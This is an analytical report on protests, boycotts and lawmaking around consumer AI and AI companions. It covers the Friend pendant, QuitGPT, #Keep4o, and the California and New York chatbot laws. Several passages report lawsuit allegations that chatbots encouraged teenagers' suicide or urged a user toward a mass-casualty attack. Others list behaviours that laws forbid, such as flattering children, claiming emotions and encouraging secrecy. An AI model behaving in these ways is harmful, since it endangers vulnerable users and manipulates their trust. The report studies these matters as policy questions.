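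Antinuclear protest increased after a planned reactor was cancelled. After a reactor was completed, it declined and protest for other causes increased. Piazza and Perretti explain that people learn from a victory that pressure works, so they stay organized even though the threat has receded. In 1964, for example, a coalition that included ranchers, students and musicians forced a utility to abandon a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, and its success helped start a national movement. The Clamshell Alliance failed to stop the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, but other groups copied its methods, including ACT UP, which occupied the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 to demand faster approval of AIDS drugs.

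A chatbot company that gives way to campaigners may therefore have to carry out the concession and then deal with more confident opponents. If it bars children from a companion app, campaigners might next make demands about lonely adults. The thermostat model instead implies that demand for further change should fall once policy moves toward what people want. Both effects could occur at once, because the general public may relax while the few people who organize protests become more ambitious.

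This finding is weak support for a policy of never giving in. Utilities did not cancel reactors at random, and some may have canceled them where they already saw opposition growing. A concession may also help a company with sales, lawsuits and legislation, even if it brings more protesters. The finding is more useful to campaigners who fear that their supporters will stop protesting after a small victory. It also suggests that organizers who lose a fight over AI companions may take up frontier AI, a form of spillover that needs no change in public opinion.

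### One author's estimates for restrained technologies

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) tried to estimate how much protest had helped restrain particular technologies. Harrison was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, the AI executive, who had cited technologies such as electricity to argue that societies almost never refuse a useful invention. Harrison thought these were poor comparisons for frontier AI, which a few rich companies are building amid rivalry between governments. Better comparisons would be technologies with similar commercial or military forces behind them and opponents with similar fears.

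For each case, Harrison estimated the probability of the outcome with protest and subtracted the probability without it. If Germany had a 60% chance of giving up nuclear power with protests and a 40% chance without them, the protests added 20 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
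| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn toward nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| End of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
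| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one person's judgments. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, warned of possible mistakes, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The ranges are most useful for comparing cases.

Two of the higher estimates concern narrow demands that the target could easily meet. SCoPEx planned to test balloon equipment in Sweden without releasing any particles. Its advisory committee put the test on hold about a month after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organization. Harrison points out that universities are probably more sensitive to such pressure than companies with large investments to protect.

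The estimates are lower where governments had strong reasons of their own to act. Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to dismantle its weapons, though protesters had earlier forced the cancellation of 11 of the 18 Soviet nuclear tests scheduled there for 1989. The chemical company DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the replacements. AI developers have no obvious substitute for frontier models that would make a ban profitable for them.

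The selection of cases is a more serious problem than the short research time. Harrison looked for technologies that societies had restrained and where protest might have helped, so campaigns that achieved nothing are missing. The midpoints of the ranges average about 24 percentage points, which is better treated as a ceiling for an ordinary campaign than as an expectation.

### Forty-three fights over AI systems

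The most relevant collection of cases for AI is in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from news coverage and earlier research. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. Each case had to involve identifiable people making a specific demand of an identifiable organization. They stopped at 43 cases, when they were learning nothing new from further cases.

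They sorted the outcomes into four levels, and one dispute could reach several of them.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Somebody who was harmed gets compensation or a corrected decision | British students got new exam grades after protests against a grading algorithm |
| System | An organization repairs or withdraws the system | An American eating-disorder charity shut down its chatbot |
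| Structural | A law, or an organization's wider practice, changes | Character.AI restricted chats for minors |
| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing | The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models |

The organizations usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues distinguish six ways of doing so. Some denied responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline told the customer that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions." Others denied or minimized the harm, or disputed the challengers' right to bring a case. Many defended the system as more objective or efficient than human judgment. Some kept the system's workings secret. Idaho called its formula for disability benefits a trade secret and withheld it from the people whose care had been cut. Others conceded a little and then delayed. Idaho agreed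 in 2017 to replace the formula and had still not finished in 2026.

Four disputes ended within a year. They concerned the British grades, the charity's chatbot, an algorithm that Stanford used to distribute COVID-19 vaccines, and a South Korean chatbot called Lee-Luda. In all four, the harm was immediate, and the responsible organization was obvious and could easily switch to an alternative. Public pressure achieved much less against facial recognition on São Paulo's metro, against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in the campaign for a pause. There, most of the feared harm lay in the future, and the demands threatened something the target badly wanted to keep.

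Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they split in much the same way as companion AI and frontier AI. A companion company can add age checks and stay in business. Character.AI, for example, restricted minors before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended. A frontier developer that agreed to a pause would give up its main business to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. Incident reporting would require it to give up far less, so the failure of the pause letter is poor evidence about how milder measures would fare.

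A success rate calculated from the 43 cases would be misleading, because Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and good documentation. One of their sources was research on algorithms that institutions had already abandoned.

### Common causes and missing failures

All research on protest has to account for events that cause both protest and policy. A reviewer of *Social Protest and Policy Change* noted that whatever provokes a movement also tends to shift public opinion and put pressure on institutions directly. After a death linked to a chatbot, parents may demonstrate while legislators, who read the same news, draft a bill they would have drafted without the protest.

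A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 states have a widely reported chatbot death and 30 do not. After a death, a state has a 60% chance of protests and, independently, a 60% chance of a new law. In the other states, both chances are 10%. Protest has no effect on the law in any state. On average, 15 states will have protests, and half of those will pass a law, compared with 21% of the 35 states without protests. Protest would therefore appear to more than double the chance of a law.

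Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing states that had similar trigger events, or by using something like rain, which changes the size of a protest and little else. They can seldom do either when studying protests against a single company.

Failed campaigns also leave fewer records. If 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and reporters cover all 10 successes but only 20 of the failures, a researcher working from newspapers would find a success rate of one in three when the true rate is one in ten. Unreported successes, such as when a company quietly changes a product after private complaints, can make the measured rate too low, but successful campaigns usually have good reason to publicize their success.

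Poll-based research has a similar problem. Barabas (2016) found that how responsive government looks depends on whether researchers start with survey questions or with the issues on the national agenda. Pollsters often don't ask about the specific options legislators are considering. They may well ask whether people worry about AI without asking about the details of an audit requirement.

### A starting estimate

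The best available base rate comes from Gilens and Page's data, because they chose proposals without regard to whether anyone had campaigned for them successfully. The government made 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes within four years, or 33%. By Bashir's count, it made 23% of the changes that neither average nor affluent Americans favored, and 47% of those that at least 80% of average Americans favored.

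For a federal frontier safety measure prominent enough for national pollsters to ask about, a forecaster could start with about a one-in-three chance of adoption within four years, or a little under one in two if 80% of the public favors it. Both figures are probably too high today, since Congress passes fewer laws than it did between 1981 and 2002. Opposition from rich developers is a reason to lower the estimate further for measures that would delay their models, and to lower it by less for incident reporting.

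Protest should only slightly change the estimate of whether a campaign will get the policy it wants. Adding zero to five percentage points seems reasonable for a typical campaign, since neither Giugni nor Gethin and Pons found much effect. Adding ten to twenty may be justified when the demand is narrow, a majority already agrees and powerful politicians are willing to act, as in some of Harrison's cases. A pause in frontier AI development is a broad demand, and its chance of being adopted is probably below one in ten. Europe's moratorium on GM crops is the best reason not to put that chance at zero, although governments there only had to withhold approvals that the law already required.

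## Protests and boycotts against consumer AI and their effect on use

A boycott might work even where a new law is unlikely to pass, because a company loses money if enough people cancel its product or never buy it. Three recent campaigns provide enough figures to check this. New Yorkers defaced advertisements for a wearable AI companion, activists asked people to give up ChatGPT, and ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed a model they loved.

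### The Friend pendant

The Friend pendant is a white disc on a cord, with a microphone and a Bluetooth link to the wearer's phone. The first version used Google's Gemini model to compose its text messages. Avi Schiffmann, the founder, began shipping it in the summer of 2025 at $129.

On August 25, 2025, the startup friend.com began advertising its AI necklace in the New York subway. Roytburg (2025) reports in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti* that the company bought 11,000 ads for about $1 million, after raising barely $7 million. The ads promised a companion that would never bail on dinner plans or leave dirty dishes in the sink. Within days, people were tearing down posters and writing on them, including one who wrote, "AI doesn't care if you live or die." According to The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), somebody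 set up an online museum of defaced ads, and another website that let visitors spray-paint a virtual ad collected nearly 6,000 submissions in less than a week.

Futurism quotes Schiffmann saying that he bought so many ads "with a lot of white space" so that New Yorkers would comment on them. But *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him admitting that he hadn't been sure they would.

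In October, opponents protested in Washington Square Park. *The Friend AI pendant's creator publicized a 'Friend protest' in NYC* describes the organizers as a coalition worried about overdependence on digital technology in general. Schiffmann posted the flyer online, took an overnight flight to New York and brought a film crew. He said he had no part in planning the event, and the organizers said they had invited him. The crowd tore up a paper cutout of the pendant, chanting "Get real friends." Schiffmann signed a handwritten promise not to sell the company to big technology firms for surveillance. He gave up little by signing, since by his account to Duffy, in *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*, nobody had offered to buy it.

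Most of this was diffuse discomfort that happened to be visible. The people who wrote on posters weren't organized and didn't ask for anything the company could grant. The protest had organizers and a target, but the organizers demanded far less than withdrawing the product or keeping it from children.

### Why so few people bought it

Schiffmann, the source of all the sales figures, reported about 3,100 pendants sold by early October 2025 and around 5,000 by November. Even if the New York ads had produced every sale, the company would have spent $200 on them for each $129 pendant. Fewer people used the device than ordered it. Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website* cites a late-September investor update, according to which 434 people had activated their pendant, meaning they had sent it at least one message.

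The product worked badly. Roytburg wore the pendant for two weeks and often had to press her lips against it and repeat herself. Replies took seven to ten seconds when they came at all, and after a week and a half it forgot her name. When her partner broke up with her during a call, the pendant had caught only "fragments" and asked her to explain. Schiffmann didn't dispute her complaints and mostly said the company was working on them.

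Demand for such gadgets was also weak when they met much less hostility. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that the startup Humane received 10,000 orders for its $699 AI Pin against a goal of 100,000. The Pin overheated, users disliked it, and it disappeared from the market.

Hostility may still have put off some buyers, because a pendant is worn in public. Duffy felt uncomfortable wearing one near people who had not agreed to let it listen. Gizmodo compares this to the treatment of Google Glass. But Friend sold about 1,900 pendants between early October and November, at the height of the hostility, and some buyers may have heard of the device only because of the graffiti. The company also opened a free chatbot on its website. Schiffmann claimed it had 200,000 users, though he counted anyone who had sent a single message. Many people were evidently curious enough to try a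 Friend when they could do so for free and in private.

Poor performance and weak demand therefore explain most of the result. Friend's second version, released on July 30, 2026, offers a better test. It has a speaker, so it can answer aloud, and costs $249, plus $9.99 a month for memory that lasts longer than 30 days (Popa, 2026, *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*). Schiffmann says the first run of 5,000 sold out, and he hopes to sell 50,000 of the new version. If the new version picks up speech well and still sells badly, poor performance will no longer be a good explanation.

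Privacy law has restricted the pendant more than vandalism has. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had kept the pendant out of Europe to avoid regulatory trouble, although the company later advertised in Paris. Larger companies have not taken the New York reaction as a warning. PYMNTS's *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's first device will be a screenless speaker built to act as a humanlike companion.

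### QuitGPT

Young, mostly left-leaning activists began the QuitGPT campaign in early 2026. They objected to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. They asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and persuade others to do the same.

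The campaign grew quickly after February 28, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that the government had blacklisted Anthropic hours earlier for refusing such a deal on ethical grounds. These events gave people who were already uneasy about OpenAI a new reason to leave and a well-known rival to switch to.

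Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The most widely repeated estimate was that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, but the other figures better indicate how much use changed.

| What Sensor Tower measured | Change |
|---|---|
| One-star reviews, February 28 | Up 775% on the day before |
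| US uninstalls, February 28 | Up 295% on the day before |
| US uninstalls, daily average, February 28 to March 3 | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| US downloads, February 28 | Down 13% on the day before |
| US website visits, March 1 | Down 17% on a week earlier |
| US daily app users, March 1 | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily app users, March 2 | Up 3% on the day before |

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day. Lee does not say how many people that was. If one American user in 1,000 normally deletes ChatGPT each day, the jump would bring that to about four in 1,000, or 0.4% of users. In Lee's post, 9% appears to be the usual day-to-day change in the number of uninstalls, but IBTimes UK described it as the app's "average daily churn". An app that lost 9% of its users every day and gained none would lose 94% of them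 within a month.

The drop in website visits is the strongest sign that some people used ChatGPT less. But Sensor Tower's estimates end on March 3, too early to show whether those people came back. The worldwide number of users barely fell. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports 250.5 million daily users on mobile devices alone.

QuitGPT's own numbers are hard to compare. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports the campaign's claim in March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which included sharing a message or registering on the website. In June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel. Nobody outside the campaign can check how many people kept those pledges. If all of them did, and all had been paying customers, OpenAI would have lost about 1.4%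 of the roughly 50 million subscribers it reported that February. That would be a lot for a small group of volunteers, but a company growing as fast as OpenAI could replace those customers quickly.

### Where the quitters went

Many of the people who left ChatGPT seem to have switched to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Lee, Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day. It was now first in the US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier. On March 2 more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. Claude's in-app subscription revenue also rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some of the new users were paying.

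Download totals don't show whether the same people left ChatGPT and joined Claude. Some new Claude users probably kept ChatGPT, and others may never have used a chatbot. The analytics firm Similarweb, quoted in Tech Newsday, also cautioned that other causes may have contributed to Claude's growth. Still, switching is the most plausible explanation, because ChatGPT's downloads fell just as Claude's soared. There is no comparable sign that people gave up chatbots altogether.

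The boycott therefore moved customers from one frontier developer to another. This can be a useful way to punish a company when a rival behaves better, because the rival gains. Anthropic gained customers by refusing a contract, and other companies will have noticed. But the method requires an acceptable rival. People who want all frontier developers to pause have none, so they must give up the product altogether.

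In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in September that the leading developers admit to building something extremely dangerous without public consent and have no serious plan for making it safe. A person who joins this boycott may lose hours of work a week and barely affects any company's income. Olson's free-rider problem is therefore much worse here than for QuitGPT, whose supporters lost little by changing apps.

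QuitGPT's organizers have since turned to elections. On their campaign website, *Bleeding the Future*, they ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation. Brockman has given the committee another $25 million. More than 50 organizations have joined the campaign, and the signatories include Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. The boycott barely changed how many people use ChatGPT, but it gave its organizers a name, a mailing list and allies. Piazza and Perretti found that antinuclear activists also kept organizing after their first fight ended.

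### Users who fought to keep a model

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag, written on X between August 6 and 14.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One person mourned "my ChatGPT-4o, best AI friend and emotional support cryptid". Another wrote that a companion named Rui was no longer Rui without 4o, so switching to a different chatbot would not have helped. QuitGPT's supporters, by contrast, could replace ChatGPT in a few minutes.

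Lai also asked why some users went from grieving privately to making demands. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% invoked rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. People seem to have made political claims because OpenAI gave them no option, rather than because they were especially attached. The evidence is thin because the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

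OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. This was an exceptionally quick victory for a consumer protest, and it fits the pattern in Pi and colleagues' cases, because OpenAI could easily grant the demand. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With ChatGPT's user base, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not give in.

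Anyone who wants to restrict AI companions has to account for these users. In Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, an industry faces an unorganized public. #Keep4o users are a third group, small but intensely motivated, who would lose something they value every day. They can also testify, so a legislator who has listened to a bereaved parent may next hear from a disabled or isolated adult who credits a chatbot with keeping them alive.

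How hard these users fight will depend on the restriction. An age limit takes only some privacy from adults, and a reminder that the chatbot is a machine is merely irritating. Users are more likely to fight rules about how a companion behaves. If a regulator ordered a company to make its companion less flattering because flattery can encourage delusions, a devoted user might feel that a friend had been replaced. In 2023 the makers of Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users described the change as their companion's death. The company soon restored the feature for existing customers.

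Companies can also make such attachments harder to regulate. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, quotes a pledge on Friend's website that no update will aim to erase a companion's identity or fundamentally change "who they have become". A government that later required companions to behave differently would force the company to break this promise, and owners might well blame the government. Lai recommends that companies plan for a model's retirement by offering archives, continued access or ways to carry a relationship over to its successor. Legislators could reduce opposition by requiring these measures and advance notice. If Lai is right about the effect of lost choice, letting users choose among several safe versions should also help.

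### Coalitions against AI in general

On the Saturday that ChatGPT's uninstalls jumped, a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have offices. The organizers included PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, and Pull the Plug, a newer group with broader complaints. Some marchers were angry about low-quality AI content and abusive images, and others about lost jobs, killer robots or human extinction, a mixture that Luccioni and LaCroix criticize.

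A turnout of a few hundred is small compared with the tens of thousands who went to Creys-Malville in 1977. Similar events in the United States have also been small. 404 Media followed about a hundred people through New York on a July 4 weekend as they went to hold a mock trial of OpenAI. Since Kolb and Giugni found that turnout mattered less than having allies in government, it matters more whether such groups can agree on a policy that a politician could enact.

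Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, helped bring the supporters together. The declaration's demands fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding companies responsible. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Before releasing chatbots and companions for children, companies would also have to test them for risks such as encouraging suicide.

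The declaration therefore puts companion rules and frontier rules in one program. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has explained the political reasoning. Once a law requires tests to protect children, he expects legislators to ask why the same companies needn't test whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. This is the kind of spillover Kingdon described, and it requires the first law to pass in a form that legislators can extend, such as a duty to test before release rather than an age check.

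Bannon and Rice can both sign a statement that humans should remain in charge, but they would probably disagree about which agency should enforce it and how much power that agency should have. The coalition behind Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, called for October 20, 2026, is even more varied. It includes a nurses' union, climate groups, Women's March, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Public Citizen has documented deaths linked to AI companions, while Stop the AI Race focuses on frontier development. Organizations from the two fields can evidently work together, but their members may still care about only one of the two issues, and the list of partners doesn't show how many people will walk out.

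### Stigma toward people with AI companions

Researchers know less about how people judge users of AI companions than about how people judge the companions themselves. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users for *My Chatbot Companion* (2021). The users generally found the relationship rewarding, but some reported a sense of stigma. Interviews with 18 volunteers cannot show how common this is, and people who are most ashamed of having a companion are unlikely to volunteer.

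A larger study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), analyzed 1,506 popular posts on a Reddit forum for people with artificial partners. Members treated the forum as a refuge from the judgment of outsiders. More posts described relationships that had developed by accident, often while the person was using a general chatbot for something else, than relationships the person had sought. Such a forum attracts people who feel they need a refuge, so the study probably overstates how much stigma the average companion user faces.

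*Why Most Resist AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reports experiments on why people disapprove of AI companions. Participants thought companions were more available and less judgmental than people, but denied that a relationship with one could be real because they believed an AI cannot feel anything for the user in return. Talking with a companion made participants somewhat more accepting, although it did not change this belief. This is a reason to expect resistance to weaken as more people try companions, though people who accept the product may still not respect a user who calls a companion their husband.

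Sellers seem aware of the stigma. Schiffmann has said the challenge of his customer videos is making "lonely weirdos look cool". Yet the strangers who stopped Roytburg on three occasions while she wore the pendant mostly wanted to know what she thought of it. Stigma is probably strongest toward people with artificial romantic partners and weakest toward those who occasionally ask a general chatbot for advice, something outsiders can hardly tell apart from ordinary use.

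Stigma could also affect legislation. People who hide a relationship are less likely to defend it at a public hearing, and politicians may find it easier to restrict a product when other people regard its users as pathetic. #Keep4o suggests a limit to this effect, because users can protest online without giving their real names.

### Which outcome the market evidence supports

Sales and usage figures do not show that the market rejected these products. Friend sold few pendants, but so did a rival that attracted far less hatred, and its maker has returned with a more expensive model. ChatGPT lost some American users for a few days, many of them to a similar product. Character.AI restricted minors' access under legal and political pressure rather than because customers had left.

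Acceptance with some stigma fits the evidence better than rejection, at least among adults. People keep using chatbots while disapproving of certain uses and companies. Acceptance is not complete, since opposition is becoming more organized, though its effect on sales has not yet grown. The evidence would point toward rejection if active use of AI companions fell across the whole market for several months without a matching rise in the use of general chatbots, or if the main app stores refused to carry companion apps.

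People can accept a product and still want it regulated, so market figures are a poor guide to whether regulation will follow. Companies that cite high use as proof of public approval overlook this, as do campaigners who take a failed boycott to mean that the public doesn't care.

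## The record of lawmaking on AI companions

Legislators began restricting AI companions while the companies that make them were still gaining users. New York and California have each passed two laws on AI companions since the spring of 2025. By the end of July 2026, only about one in six of that year's state chatbot bills had become law, but nearly half of the 34 states where JCOTS found such bills had passed at least one.

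### From complaint to law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika to stop using Italians' data |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies in Florida |
| October 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | California senators introduce SB 243, a companion bill |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, dies after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide |
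| May 2025 | New York enacts the first American companion law |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, and Character.AI announces new limits on minors |
| April 2026 | China issues rules for human-like AI services |
| September 2026 | California enacts a stricter law, named after Raine |
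| October 2026 | New York enacts a stricter law, S 9051 |

California's first law came 20 months after Setzer's death and its second 17 months after Raine's. Each law came about a year after the family's lawsuit, which is quick for a legislature that has to draft, amend and vote on a bill within an annual calendar.

Italy acted sooner because its regulator could apply the EU's general privacy law without waiting for a new law or a death. The regulator objected that Replika had no real age check and could give children sexual replies, and in 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. The United States has no comparable general privacy law, so American families went to court.

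Their lawyers mostly treat the chatbot as a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims: the design was unreasonably dangerous, and the company failed to warn users or parents, was negligent, and misled the public about safety. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Setzer case continue despite the companies' argument that the Constitution protected what the chatbot wrote. According to an advocacy group's testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

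The suits had effects long before any settlement. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers after the Raines accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death suits. Complaints also spread to other companies and to cases involving adults. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a father's suit alleging that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself.

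After the families acted, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the main developers in August 2025 demanding safeguards. The FTC then ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companions for safety, limited children's use and warned parents. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. States have been more aggressive. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued it in May over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so in October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

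In late October 2025, a day after senators introduced a federal bill to keep minors off AI companions, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, a step beyond what any American law then required. JCOTS reports that minors' accounts now run on a separate, more conservative model that blocks sexual and violent material. The effect on teenagers is hard to judge from total use. The company had said that less than a tenth of its users were minors, based on self-reported ages, so use would have fallen by less than 10% even if all of them had left. Teenagers who had entered a false birthday could have stayed, and those who switched to ChatGPT would still be confiding in a chatbot.

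### What the main laws require

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law, in force November 2025 | Companions, for users of any age | Make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are talking to a machine |
| California's SB 243, in force January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exemptions | Keep and publish a suicide-prevention protocol; for known minors, remind them every three hours to take a break and limit sexual material |
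| California's SB 1119, signed September 2026 | The same kinds of chatbot, for children | Assess and reduce risks to children, undergo independent audits, limit time and alert parents to threats of self-harm |
| New York's S 9051, in force January 2027 | Almost any general chatbot, for minors and users of unknown age | Avoid 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature and check ages |

New York put its first AI companion law in the state budget, so legislators never had to vote on it separately. California's SB 243 is narrower than it looks, because it exempts customer service bots, video game characters and smart speakers. But it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which New York's laws do not.

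S 9051 reaches much further, covering any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else, so an airline's bot that can also talk about a breakup could fall under the law. Prohibited behavior includes claiming to be a real person or to have emotions, flattering a child, and encouraging secrecy. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that requires no government identification, and must then delete the data. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

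The main weakness of S 9051 is vagueness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A chatbot that praises a child's essay might be encouraging the child or flattering them. A nervous company could respond by making its chatbot dull for teenagers or excluding them.

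California's newer law focuses on how companies manage risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the late-June version. By default, a child could spend at most one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day in total, and the chatbot would keep no memory of earlier conversations unless a parent agreed otherwise. Companies would have to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of serious risk. Auditors' reports would go to the attorney general, who could share them with researchers under confidentiality agreements.

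SB 1119 is therefore closer than New York's list of forbidden remarks to the kind of law Max Tegmark hopes legislators will extend to frontier AI. The nonprofit news site CalMatters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two bills that week on standards for independent AI auditors. As a result, California may soon have more people qualified to do such work.

China's rules came from a regulator rather than a legislature, so there is no vote to report. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and issued the measures in April 2026. The draft addressed adults' emotional dependence as well as children's safety. It would require providers to remind people to take a break after two hours, have a human take over when a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Large services would also need a security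 assessment.

### How California weakened one bill and strengthened the next

SB 243 first passed the California Senate by 28 votes to 4. That version would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users into staying longer, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. The final law omits that ban and includes several exemptions that legislators added at the industry's request. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support. Common Sense's founder, James Steyer, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

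Both groups moved to a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual conversation. No developer can promise that a language model will never do these things, so companies might have had to exclude minors altogether. Newsom cited that risk as a reason for vetoing the bill on October 13, 2025, the same day he signed SB 243. Technology companies and their coalitions had spent little for their size on lobbying against the chatbot measures, at least $2.5 million in six months according to an advocacy group cited in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

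Californians can also propose laws by ballot, and a week after the veto Common Sense filed a measure that repeated much of AB 1064, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI prepared a rival measure, and the two sides merged their proposals in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure*, 2026). Other child-safety groups objected to making law through a private agreement, so the sponsors dropped the merged measure. Legislators then used it as a basis for SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39 to 0.

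Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said OpenAI had lobbied against it (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). But on August 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. That bill let companies keep teenagers as customers and required reasonable precautions rather than near-perfect behavior, and OpenAI already had many of the required controls. The prospect of a harsher ballot measure had presumably made a compromise more attractive.

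Smaller companies had less reason to welcome SB 1119. The American Innovators Network complained that it would cost startups disproportionately, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The law is therefore poor evidence for Wilson's view that an unorganized public can defeat a united industry, because the industry was divided and its best-known company was on the winning side.

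The history fits Kingdon's policy windows much better, because legislators responded to new events largely with text that already existed. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* points out that senators had introduced SB 243 before Raine died, and that his death then brought it more attention. The law named after him is derived from a bill that Newsom had vetoed before most states had acted.

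The thermostatic model fits this record less well, because California adopted a stricter law within 11 months of the first. This doesn't refute the model, since plaintiffs kept filing new lawsuits and child-safety groups loudly called the first law a failure. In addition, the people asking for stricter rules were advocates and legislators, while Wlezien's model concerns the general public.

### Google and the exemptions

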